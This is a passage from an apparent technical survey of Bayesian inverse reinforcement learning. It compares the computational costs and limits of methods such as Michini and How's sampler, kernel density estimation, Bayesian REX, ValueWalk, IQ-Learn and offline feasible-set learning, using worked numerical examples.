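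Results on larger problems are mixed. On grids of 576 and 1,024 squares, when the learner's prior was the Gaussian that had generated the true rewards, the MAP policy lost less value than the policy for PolicyWalk's mean reward in all four comparisons. With a uniform prior, it lost less in three of the four, but the MAP reward weights were further from the truth in all four. In a simulated car race with 3,150 states, an expert who liked speed took 20 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the MAP policy and 33 for the policy for the mean reward. Some of these gaps may reflect PolicyWalk's slow mixing, since stopping the walk too early gives a poor estimate of the mean.

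Choi and Kim prove that several older, non-Bayesian algorithms are MAP searches under a suitable prior and likelihood. This unification is useful, but it also shows a limitation of MAP search. Like those algorithms, it returns only one reward, not the posterior distribution needed to compute a credible interval or a CVaR.

### Concentrating on states near the demonstrations

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the observation that demonstrations often cover a small part of the environment. Changing the reward of a distant state barely alters the likelihood, so PolicyWalk accepts nearly every such change and spends many steps letting those rewards wander. Michini and How give each state a relevance score based on its similarity to the states in the demonstrations:

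$$\mathrm{rel}(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{s' \in D} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant Z scales the scores so that the highest is 1, and σ sets how far relevance spreads. To propose a change, the sampler draws a state at random, keeps it with probability rel(s), and otherwise draws again. A second modification, called cooling, raises the acceptance ratio to a power that grows during the run, so the sampler becomes less likely to accept moves to less probable rewards.

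In *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, Michini (2013) describes a test on a 15 × 15 grid divided into rooms, with 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The policy converged about three times faster than PolicyWalk's with cooling alone, and about ten times faster with cooling and relevance. The final policy differed from the expert's actions about half as often as PolicyWalk's. Each sampling step still ran value iteration over the whole grid, so the speedup came entirely from taking fewer steps.

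Both modifications distort the posterior samples. The relevance score does not change the distribution that the sampler would eventually reach, because every move remains as likely to be proposed as its reverse. But with the narrower of the two kernels Michini tried (σ = 0.1), a square next to a visited one has a relevance of the order of e^−50, so its reward never moves from its starting value. The samples therefore show no uncertainty about states the expert never visited, where uncertainty should be greatest. Cooling changes the target distribution itself and in practice turns the sampler into another search for the mode. Michini's schedule starts with an exponent of 25, at which the sampler accepts a proposal half as probable as the current reward about three times in a hundred million, instead of half the time.

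Michini's thesis also reduces the amount of planning. Its method explains behaviour as the pursuit of subgoals, each a single state with a positive reward, and considers only states that the expert visited. It plans once for each candidate subgoal, then uses sampling only to infer which subgoal each recorded action served. On a 20 × 20 grid, setup took 15.3 seconds and each sampling pass took 0.21 seconds. The whole run took 17 seconds, compared with 344 seconds for standard Bayesian IRL, which needed 3.27 seconds per step.

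On larger grids the program also avoids planning over every state. It starts with the demonstrated states and their neighbours, plans on those, simulates the resulting policy, and adds any new states the simulation reaches. However, a reward made of single-state subgoals can't express, for example, a mild dislike of mud wherever it occurs.

### Sharing the work among processors

Demonstrations from a mixed group of experts require more planning because there are several rewards to infer. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler, whose timings appear in the previous section, does not fix the number of groups in advance. In each pass, it compares every demonstration with each existing group's reward and with a new reward, drawn from the prior, that would start a new group. It then proposes a change to each group's reward. With 20 demonstrations and two groups, each pass involves about 22 new rewards,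 so 500 passes involve about 11,000, and the program plans for each one using the known dynamics.

Running the sampler in parallel divides this planning among several processors but doesn't reduce the total. Two processes ran 2.76 times as fast as one and sorted the demonstrations slightly better, scoring 0.91 against 0.80. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the more than twofold gain to the way their software compiles code. Eight processes gave the largest speed-up, 4.79 times, but sorted the demonstrations not much better than chance.

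Adding processors also can't help when the experts behave too much alike. With three kinds of expert, the single-process sampler found the right number of groups but scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on sorting experts into them, because the experts' paths overlapped.

### Planning in advance and interpolating

Another approach is to plan for a limited set of rewards and estimate the likelihood of the rest. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) choose this set one reward at a time in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*. They fit a Gaussian process to the log-likelihoods computed so far, then plan for the reward with the largest expected improvement over the best one found.

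An ordinary kernel works badly here because adding a constant to a reward can move it far away in parameter space without changing the behaviour. The method therefore compares rewards by how strongly each favours the expert's trajectories over random ones with the same start and length. It produces a map of the likelihood, with error bars for rewards on which the planner has not been run. One would have to combine this map with a prior to approximate a posterior.

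Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do all their planning before sampling begins. They choose k training rewards, find the best policy for each, and record demonstrations from those policies. The result is m records, each with a state, an action and the reward that produced them. The likelihood of an expert's state and action under a new reward R is then a weighted average over the records:

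$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{K\big(d_s((s,a),(s_j,a_j))/h\big)\; K'\big(d_r(R,R_j)/h'\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} K'\big(d_r(R,R_\ell)/h'\big)}$$

The functions K and K′ are large when two items are close and fall towards zero as the distances d_s and d_r grow, while h and h′ set how quickly they fall. Suppose the estimated density at the expert's state and action is 0.4 for agents trained on reward A and 0.1 for agents trained on reward B. A candidate reward halfway between A and B weights them equally and gets 0.25, while one that gives A three times the weight of B gets 0.325. The sampler repeats only this averaging and does no planning. Unlike the Boltzmann likelihood, the formula gives the density of the state as well as the action, so the states the expert visited also count as evidence.

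Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the expert's behaviour as both datasets grow to infinity, if the training rewards cover the space well enough. The theorem gives no rate, and the coverage condition is demanding. With the Gaussian kernels and Euclidean distances that the paper generally uses, the squared length of R cancels from the fraction, which then depends on R only through its dot products with the differences between training rewards. So k training rewards can inform at most k − 1 directions in reward space, and the posterior is the same as the prior in every other direction.

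In the smallest experiment, a grid of four squares, the true reward is 1 in the last square. The two training rewards put the 1 in the first and second squares, respectively. By this calculation, the data can only provide information about the difference between the rewards of the first two squares. Mandyam and colleagues nonetheless report a posterior more concentrated around the true reward than that of standard Bayesian IRL, which the published formula doesn't explain. On a 5 × 5 grid with three training rewards, the posterior mean led to the correct corner but was wrong in some other squares.

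They therefore recommend describing the reward with a few features. For a simulator of sepsis treatment with 46 measurements per state, a neural network compressed the state and action to three features, and four training rewards were enough to inform all three weights. With fewer than 1,000 expert records, the sampled rewards led to better policies than AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's variational method. AVRIL used only the expert's records, but adding a prior based on the training data did not consistently make its policies as good.

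Producing the training demonstrations requires knowing the dynamics or having a simulator, unless a dataset of agents with known rewards already exists. Bajgar and colleagues left the method out of their 2024 offline comparison for this reason.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues remove planning from inference altogether, by asking for different data. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), takes a set of trajectories and a list of pairs in which one trajectory is better than the other. If 𝒫 is the list of pairs (i, j) in which trajectory j ranks above trajectory i, the likelihood is

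$$p(\mathcal{P} \mid R) = \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\tau_j)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta R(\tau_i)\big) + \exp\big(\beta R(\tau_j)\big)}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_{s\in\tau} R(s)$$

Here β measures how reliable the rankings are. Computing the Boltzmann likelihood of an action requires planning, because it depends on how much reward the agent could collect after that action and after every alternative. The ranking likelihood only adds up the rewards of the states visited in two recorded trajectories. A similar likelihood is common for language models, with texts in place of trajectories.

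Evaluating a deep network on every frame for each proposed reward would still be slow. Bayesian REX therefore fixes all but the last layer of the network, so that the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), a weighted sum of features φ(s). The total for a trajectory becomes

$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s\in\tau}\varphi(s)$$

The program computes each Φ once and stores it. Suppose the features are hits and crashes, and the better trajectory has 3 hits and 1 crash while the worse has 1 hit and 2 crashes. Under the weights (0.6, −0.8), their totals are 1 and −1, so with β = 1 the observed ranking has probability 0.88. Under (0, 1), which rewards crashing, it has probability 0.27.

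Before sampling, the network learns the features from the pixels of the demonstrations. It learns to predict the action taken between two frames, the next frame, and the time between two frames, and to reconstruct a frame from its features. It also learns to predict the rankings. Combining the ranking task with the others worked better than either alone. The Atari experiments used 64 features and 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs. Computing the total reward of all 12 demonstrations under a proposed reward function takes only 64 × 12 = 768 multiplications.

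A laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes, or 3 milliseconds each, without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian IRL needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample. The five minutes do not include training the features. The samples are also correlated because they are successive steps of a random walk, so Brown and colleagues kept only one in 20 in their experiments to reduce the correlation.

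Getting a policy still requires planning. The ranking likelihood contains no actions or transition probabilities, so the posterior indicates which states are desirable but not how to reach them. Brown and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning in the game emulator, once for the mean reward and once for the MAP reward. They compared the results with those of T-REX, an earlier method that learns a single reward from the same kind of rankings. All scores except the best demonstration's are averages.

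| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game and T-REX in three of the five. Its lead over T-REX in Space Invaders is about one standard error over 30 runs, so it could easily be chance. Keeping a distribution can't explain the large leads in Beam Rider and Breakout, because the MAP reward did at least as well as the mean there. The pre-trained features are a more likely cause. In Enduro and Seaquest, the mean reward scored well above the MAP reward, so averaging clearly helped, contrary to Choi and Kim's preference for the mode. The rankings came from the true game scores,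 so these results don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes in ranking.

The distribution is more useful for judging a policy's risk. One or a few runs of a policy give its average feature totals, and multiplying these by each sampled w gives the policy's return under that reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a true score of zero, but its mean predicted return (102.5) was higher than that of the best partly trained player (57.6) because it survived until the emulator timed out. The 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, against 31.5 for the player, so the problem was visible in the lower tail.

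In Breakout, the 5th percentile ranked two policies in the wrong order. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 but had a 5th percentile of −370, while a policy that never released the ball scored zero and had a 5th percentile of 1. The MAP policy reached parts of the game that no demonstration had shown. Adding one ranked run of each policy corrected the order.

Ranked trajectories can be less useful than optimal demonstrations. On small grids with four features, Bayesian REX lost 1.78 in value with two ranked random trajectories, while Bayesian IRL lost 0.04 with two optimal demonstrations. With ten of each, the two methods performed equally well. Bayesian IRL was significantly better when both methods were given only optimal demonstrations, and more than five of them. In that case, Bayesian REX had to create its own rankings by treating random behaviour as worse than the demonstrations.

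### Comparing the prices

| Method | Done once | Repeated | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP search | Planning for each new policy region | Gradient steps and region checks | No distribution; needs dynamics |
| Michini and How | Relevance scores | Planning at every step | Distorted distribution; needs dynamics |
| Parallel Gibbs sampling | Loading the environment onto each processor | Planning for every new reward | Hardware and worse sorting; needs dynamics |
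| Kernel density | Planning for k training rewards | Weighted averages | Coverage of reward space; usually needs dynamics |
| Bayesian REX | Feature training and trajectory totals | A few hundred multiplications | Ranking labels; needs a simulator for the policy |

Bayesian REX saves by far the most computation, and it is a reasonable choice when someone can rank whole trajectories and a simulator is available. Kernel density estimation suits problems with two or three reward weights and many experts to study, because the same training set can be used for every expert. For hospital records with no simulator and no rankings, none of these methods can provide both a distribution over rewards and a policy.

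## Computing rewards from action values

Getting from a reward to the Q-values in the Boltzmann likelihood takes planning. The opposite direction is much easier, because one can rearrange the Bellman equation to give the reward directly:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Suppose an action has a Q-value of 2 and leads to a state where the best action has a Q-value of 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the implied immediate reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65.

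### Subtraction in place of planning

Call the two states A and B, and suppose that B's only action leads back to A. The implied reward in B is then 1.5 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.3, so two subtractions give both rewards. To recover the Q-values from the rewards, one can guess that both are zero and apply the Bellman equation again and again:

| Round | Q-value in A | Q-value in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
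| 1 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| 51 | 1.99 | 1.49 |

The values settle slowly because each round removes only a tenth of the largest remaining error. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that, in general, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99 and the same starting error, getting within 0.01 of the answer could take 528 rounds instead of 51. Neither state in this loop offers a choice, so one could solve it with two linear equations. When there are choices, the planner also has to find the best policy.

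For any set of Q-values, the subtraction gives rewards under which those Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, and each reward function has only one set of optimal Q-values. Searching over Q-values therefore covers the same possibilities as searching over rewards, as long as every state-action pair can have its own reward. Bajgar and colleagues rely on this one-to-one correspondence in their 2026 method.

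### How ValueWalk takes a step

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues built an MCMC sampler called ValueWalk on this reversal. For a finite problem with known dynamics, it works as follows:

1. Propose a new Q-value for every state and action.
2. Find the highest Q-value in each state and subtract to get the implied rewards.
3. Evaluate the prior at the implied rewards, with a correction for the change of variables.
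4. Evaluate the Boltzmann likelihood at the proposed Q-values.
5. Multiply the prior and the likelihood, and use the result to accept or reject the Q-values and their rewards together.

The user still states the prior in terms of rewards, and the accepted rewards are samples from the reward posterior.

If the reward depends only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value per state instead of one per action. In the two-room example used earlier for PolicyWalk, values of 9 in room A and 10 in room B imply rewards of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. If the sampler then proposes values of 11 and 10.9, A becomes the better room to be in, and the implied rewards are 11 − 0.9 × 11 = 1.1 and 10.9 − 0.9 × 11 = 1. ValueWalk finds the new best policy just by comparing 11 with 10.9, whereas PolicyWalk needed a round of policy iteration to find it at these rewards.

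### Correcting for the change of variables

A prior density gives probability per unit of volume in the space of rewards, but ValueWalk moves through the space of Q-values. Two regions of equal volume there can correspond to regions of rewards with very different volumes. The prior on Q-values therefore needs a factor that converts between them:

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\big((I - \gamma \bar P)\,Q\big)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P)$$

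Here p_R is the prior on rewards, I is the identity matrix, and P̄ contains the probability of going from each state and action to each next state and its best action. The product (I − γP̄)Q gives the rewards implied by Q. The determinant measures how much this multiplication stretches or shrinks volume.

A problem with one state shows what happens without this factor. The agent can stay, which returns it to the same state, or leave, which ends the episode. If staying is better, its implied reward is Q − 0.9Q = 0.1Q, so the subtraction shrinks volume by a factor of ten and the determinant is 0.1. If leaving is better, the determinant is 1. If the prior gives the two rewards independent Gaussian distributions with mean zero and equal variance, staying is better with probability one half. A sampler that omits the determinant gives ten times too much weight to rewards that favour staying, so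 before seeing any data it puts the probability that staying is better at 10/11, or 91%.

Bajgar and colleagues report that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, though they give no figures. The determinant depends only on the dynamics and the best policy, so it cancels from the acceptance ratio unless a proposal changes that policy, and the program can store it until then. In a deterministic environment, it depends only on the loops in which the policy can get stuck. A loop of L states contributes a factor of 1 − γ^L, so the determinant is 1 for any policy that reaches an end state from every state. Bajgar and colleagues tested on a grid with a goal that ends the episode, which may be why the omission was harmless there. The omission could matter more when the data don't show whether the expert wants to finish or keep going. Their proof that ValueWalk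 samples from the correct reward posterior assumes that the determinant is included.

### Gradients and speed

Without the planning step, the posterior density is a short formula in the Q-values that standard software can differentiate. The only obstacle is the maximum over next actions, which is not differentiable where two actions tie. ValueWalk replaces the maximum with an average that gives most of the weight to the best action. This makes the function smooth but slightly understates the next state's value.

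HMC needs these gradients at every point along the path to a proposal. If each point required a planning run, one sample could require dozens of runs. ValueWalk computes only subtractions and the likelihood at each point.

Gradients matter more as the number of unknowns grows. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that a random walk has exponentially more directions to step in as the dimension grows, but very few of them lead to other probable points. According to *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), the work needed to move a fixed distance in every coordinate grows as D² for a random walk over D unknowns and as D^(5/4) for HMC. If D grows 16-fold, the random walk needs 256 times as much work and HMC needs 32 times as much. These rates assume independent, identically distributed unknowns, which Q-values are not.

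On gridworlds with 9, 36 and 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.20, 0.71 and 0.77 seconds per effective sample. At the largest size, 1,000 effective samples would take about 13 minutes. ValueWalk was 4 times as fast as the HMC version of PolicyWalk on the smallest grid and 24 times as fast on the largest. This is the fair comparison because both methods use HMC, so it mostly isolates the effect of the reversal. ValueWalk's time per effective sample grew less than fourfold while the number of states grew 16-fold. That is better than the theory predicts even for HMC, probably because fixed overheads make up much of the time on such small problems. The timings are therefore weak evidence about grids with thousands of states.

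HMC can also lose its advantage when the posterior has several separate peaks. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith prove in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk* (2018) that HMC mixes no faster than a random walk for one class of such distributions, because the gradient near one peak contains no information about the others. This is a concern because Ramachandran and Amir expected posteriors over rewards to have several peaks. On the smallest grid, at least, the standard convergence check showed no problem after 1,000 samples.

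### What still grows

ValueWalk removes the inner loop but still has to sample every unknown. The gridworld runs used one value per state. If rewards also depended on the action, 144 states with five actions each would require 720 Q-values. If they depended on the next state as well, the sampler would need a value for every combination of state, action and next state.

The reversal also works poorly when the reward has only a few unknowns. If three numbers determine the rewards of 100 states, the state values consistent with such a reward form a three-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space, and almost every proposal will fall outside it. A sampler that works directly with the three numbers avoids this problem. In their 2025 work on choosing demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk on grids of 64 and 100 squares where every square had its own unknown reward. They used PolicyWalk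 for an environment where only the rewards of three obstacle types were unknown.

### Sampling the weights of a network

When the states are continuous or too numerous to list, ValueWalk represents the Q-values with a neural network and samples the network's weights. For each proposed set of weights, it computes the implied rewards at a chosen set of states and actions and evaluates the prior on those rewards. In the experiments, the prior was a Gaussian process, which favours similar rewards for similar states. ValueWalk computes the likelihood from the network's Q-values at the expert's states.

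The networks had to be small. Bajgar and colleagues used one hidden layer of 8 units for CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and two layers of 24 for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Assuming one output per action and counting biases, these networks have 58 and 916 weights. The other methods compared used two layers of 64 units, or about 5,000 weights for Lunar Lander. Even with its smaller networks, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours per run, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL.

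Unlike the finite version, the algorithm for networks is not exact. It has no determinant, and the usual formula would not apply, because the number of weights generally differs from the number of rewards at which the program evaluates the prior. The sampler therefore treats equal volumes of weight space as equally likely before it applies the reward prior and the data, so the resulting distribution over rewards depends partly on the network's architecture.

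A large practical benefit of sampling Q-values is that a learner without a simulator can get a policy without planning. The ValueWalk apprentice takes the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples. If a simulator is available, the learner can instead extend the sampled rewards to new states with another Gaussian process and run reinforcement learning on the extended rewards.

### Estimating the next state's value

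The implied reward contains an average over next states, which the program usually has to estimate in a large environment. With a model or simulator, it can average over sampled next states. With only a fixed log, it uses the single next state recorded for each transition. If the program can compute the probability of a next state but can't sample from the model, it can sample states from another distribution and reweight them.

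Bajgar and colleagues used the recorded next state in their control experiments to match AVRIL, and they call this approximation crude. The approximation is exact in a deterministic environment, because the recorded next state is the only possible one.

The error can be large when transitions are random. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 6 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The average next value is 5, so with γ = 0.9 the true reward is 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. If the log records the good outcome, the implied reward is too low, at 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3, and if it records the bad one, the implied reward is too high, at 6.

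The two errors cancel on average, since the mean of −3 and 6 is 1.5. This does not solve the problem, because a Gaussian prior penalises the square of the reward's distance from the prior mean. With a prior mean of zero, the correct square is 1.5² = 2.25, but the average over the two outcomes is (9 + 36)/2 = 22.5. Kang derives a general formula for this excess, in which V is the value of the next state:

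$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - \gamma V)^2\big] = \big(Q - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]\big)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

In the example, the variance of the next value is 25, so the excess is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25. More data of the same kind will not remove this excess. Because it depends on the Q-values, it also biases the sampler towards Q-values that give the possible next states equal value, even if the expert strongly preferred some of them to others.

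Bajgar and colleagues (2026) point out that a large dataset contains many transitions from similar states, which improves the approximation if the program averages the next values before it evaluates the prior. With a finite list of states, for instance, it can use the observed frequency of each next state. In continuous spaces, the exact state rarely recurs, and a smooth prior can make the problem worse because it assigns extremely low probability to rewards of −3 and 6 in two nearly identical states.

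Kang describes one remedy, which is to train a second function to predict the mean value of the next state from the current state and action. In the example, it would learn to predict 5, and the implied reward would be 1.5 whichever outcome the log contained. The method returns a single reward estimate, and the learner must already know the reward of one action in every state. For small problems, ValueWalk has a Bayesian alternative that puts a prior on the transition probabilities and samples them along with the Q-values, but this adds many more unknowns.

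CartPole and Lunar Lander are nearly deterministic, so ValueWalk's results on them provide little evidence of how serious this error is. The error would matter much more for hospital records, where patients in similar condition can respond very differently to the same drug.

### IQ-Learn

Computing rewards from action values is also useful without a posterior. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains a single Q-function by gradient steps and computes both a policy and a reward from it. Earlier methods of this type alternated between improving a reward and improving a policy for that reward, which often made training unstable.

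IQ-Learn assumes an expert who values some randomness in its actions, so it replaces the highest next Q-value with a soft maximum, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), where the sum runs over actions. If the next state has actions worth 1.5 and 0.5, the soft maximum is 1.81. An action with a Q-value of 2 then has an implied reward of 0.37, instead of the 0.65 in the first example. In one offline version, the program maximises the average over the expert's transitions of

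$$\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] \;-\; c\,\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big]^2$$

where c is a positive constant. The expression in the first bracket is the log-probability of the expert's action under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1. The second bracket contains the implied reward, calculated from one recorded next state, so the penalty keeps the rewards small. This is close to a MAP search with a Gaussian prior on rewards. A larger c corresponds to a narrower prior. The squared penalty also has the variance problem described above whenever the environment is random.

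The method imitates experts well. In the simulated control task Acrobot, it matched the expert after training offline on a single demonstration. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the implied rewards had a 0.99 correlation with the true rewards.

That correlation does not show that expert behaviour determines the reward. Kang shows that potential shaping leaves IQ-Learn's fit to the expert's behaviour unchanged, so only the penalty determines which of the shaped rewards is learned. On Hopper the penalty evidently favoured a reward close to the true one, but nothing guarantees this elsewhere. Garg and colleagues also warn against simply reusing the implied rewards under different dynamics.

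## What logged data leave undetermined when the environment is unknown

Computing a reward by subtraction still requires knowing where actions lead. The transition probabilities cancel from the posterior as a factor, but the expert's action probabilities remain, and these depend on the dynamics through the optimal Q-values.

ValueWalk samples Q-values directly, so it can compute the likelihood without the dynamics, but it still needs them to find the implied rewards. The earlier action has a Q-value of 6 and leads to a state worth either 10 or 0, with γ = 0.9. If the good outcome has probability 0.5, the implied reward is 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. If it has probability 0.9, the implied reward is 6 − 0.9 × 9 = −2.1. The Q-values are the same in both cases, so both rewards explain the expert's behaviour equally well. A learner with the wrong dynamics can therefore match every recorded action and still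 infer the wrong reward.

### A path that nobody took

Suppose a hiker comes to a fork three times and goes straight each time. Going straight has a Q-value of 1. A nearby lake is worth either 2 or 0 to the hiker. The learner considers the two values equally likely and takes β = 1.

If the learner knows that the side path leads to the lake, the hiker's choices are evidence that the lake is worth little. Each choice has probability 0.73 if the lake is worth 0 and 0.27 if it is worth 2, so after three choices the probability that it is worth 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If the side path instead leads to a dead end worth 0 and the lake is out of reach, each choice has probability 0.73 whatever the lake is worth, so the probability that the lake is worth 0 should stay at 0.5. The log doesn't show which map is right, because nobody took the side path.

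A learner who gives the two maps equal prior probability must consider four combinations of map and reward. The hiker's three choices have probability 0.02 if the lake is valuable and the side path leads to it, and 0.39 under each of the other three combinations. The posterior probability that the lake is worth 0 is therefore 0.66. The probability that the side path leads to the lake falls from 0.5 to 0.34, so the choices are evidence about the map as well as the reward.

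If the hiker went straight on a thousand times, those three combinations would still be equally probable, and the probability that the lake is worth 0 would never exceed 2/3. (A hiker with β = 1 would soon try the side path and reveal where it goes, but a very reliable expert might never do so.)

Averaging over the possible maps before inferring the hiker's rewards makes the inference too confident, because it treats the hiker as sharing the learner's uncertainty even if the hiker knows the way. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that, where the true dynamics are unknown, ValueWalk can draw next states from a learned model that includes the learner's uncertainty about the dynamics. In this example, the averaged model gives the side path equal chances of leading to the lake and the dead end. The probability that the lake is worth 0 is then 0.76 after three choices and approaches 1 after many.

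### What partial coverage can and cannot show

Some theorists study the set of all rewards consistent with the expert's behavior, called the feasible set, without assigning probabilities to them. The original definition required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires only that the policy earn the highest possible expected return from the starting states. It studies problems with finitely many states, episodes of H steps and an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation.

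Under the new definition, the learner needs to know the expert's actions only in states the expert visits. It still needs to know where every other action would have led, because a reward function is feasible only if no alternative would have led to a higher return under it. A log contains no transitions for actions that nobody took. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set therefore cannot be learned from data with partial coverage, even with infinitely many trajectories.

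One can learn an inner and an outer bound on the set of feasible rewards. The inner set contains the rewards feasible under every dynamics consistent with the log, and the outer set contains those feasible under at least one. In the hiker example, a reward of 0 for the lake is in both sets. A reward of 2 is only in the outer set, because it fits the hiker's behaviour only if the side path is a dead end. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the same data.

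Their simpler algorithm, IRLO, estimates the two sets from the expert's demonstrations and a second log of transitions. To reach an error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of trajectories it needs in the second log is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3 Z \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S_{\max}\Big)$$

plus a term for finding rarely visited states and actions. Z counts the combinations of state, action and time step that the log covers, and S_max is the largest number of states it covers at any one time step. The number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on ε, since they only have to show what the expert does in each state it visits. If 1% of trajectories pass through some state, about 300 trajectories are enough to include it with 95% probability.

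With finite data, IRLO's estimated sets may fail to bracket the true one. A second algorithm, PIRLO, allows for this by considering all dynamics within a margin of error of the estimated ones. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the reward fits all of them. With high probability, the inner set then contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains all of them. This guarantee adds a term to the sample bound that grows with H⁶. PIRLO can also classify a reward produced by another method as feasible, infeasible or undecided, which Lazzati and colleagues tried on highway driving data. The time per check grows with the square of the number of states, so the algorithm is not suitable for very large problems.

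The most discouraging result is that, with only demonstrations, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead to exactly the same next states, in which case the expert's choice would be optimal only if its immediate reward were at least as high.

Suppose the operator of a can-collecting robot always recharges it at low charge. Recharging earns nothing, while searching once more would earn 1 but strand the robot. From demonstrations alone, the learner can't be certain that this reward is feasible, because the log doesn't record what happens when the robot searches at low charge. Lazzati and colleagues observe that this limitation brings inverse reinforcement learning close to behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring any reward. Even a few auxiliary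 transitions can help. If the learner knows where an untried action leads, and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action, the inner set (the rewards certain to be feasible) includes some that favour the untried action in the short term.

### Too many states to visit

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) tests whether structure in the environment can make up for missing data. It studies linear Markov decision processes, in which d known features describe each state and action, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The learner can explore the environment and ask what the expert would do in any state.

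They prove that even under these generous conditions, with a finite state space and a deterministic expert, learning the feasible set to a fixed accuracy takes a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states. Linearity restricts the reward and the dynamics, but the expert's choice in one state can still rule out rewards that fit its choices everywhere else. If the learner already knows the expert's whole policy, the number of exploration episodes it needs depends on d instead of the number of states.

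Their way around the obstacle is to grade rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. The non-compatibility of a reward is the return that the expert gives up if that reward is the true one:

$$\bar C(r) = J^*(r) - J^{E}(r)$$

Here J\*(r) is the best achievable expected return under r, and J^E(r) is the expert's expected return under r. Rewards in the feasible set score zero. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who eats a muffin when a cake and a bad vegetable soup are also available. The expert's true rewards for the muffin, cake and soup are 1, 0.99 and −1.

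| Candidate | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps muffin and cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Prefers soup to both | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Likes soup, hates cake | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three candidates, although the first is nearly right. Non-compatibility distinguishes the first from the second but not from the third, which is badly wrong about both cake and soup. The expert eats only muffins, so the demonstrations provide no information about cake or soup.

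This approach's algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using the demonstrations. Then, for any candidate reward, it estimates the expert's return from the demonstrations and the best possible return by planning with the exploration data. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold. When rewards are linear in the features, the expert's return depends only on its average feature totals, much as in Bayesian REX, so the algorithm needs at most on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories, regardless of the number of states.

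CATY-IRL needs live exploration and plans again for each reward, which brings back the inner loop. The paper contains no experiments, and Lazzati and colleagues consider the linearity assumptions too strong for most real applications.

### What carries over to a posterior

These results concern sets of rewards, not Bayesian posteriors. They use no prior and require an estimate to be accurate with high probability even in the worst case. A Bayesian learner can compute a posterior from any data, and that posterior could be narrow or even right without contradicting the theorems.

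When the log can't determine the dynamics, the prior over dynamics affects the posterior over rewards, and more data of the same kind won't change this. In the hiker example, equal prior probabilities for the two maps kept the probability of a worthless lake below 2/3. With a prior probability of 0.9 on the map with the lake path, the limit would have been 0.91. A prior that links similar states can also produce an estimate from far fewer samples than there are states. The lower bound allows this, but the accuracy of the estimate for an unseen state then depends on how well the assumed similarity holds.

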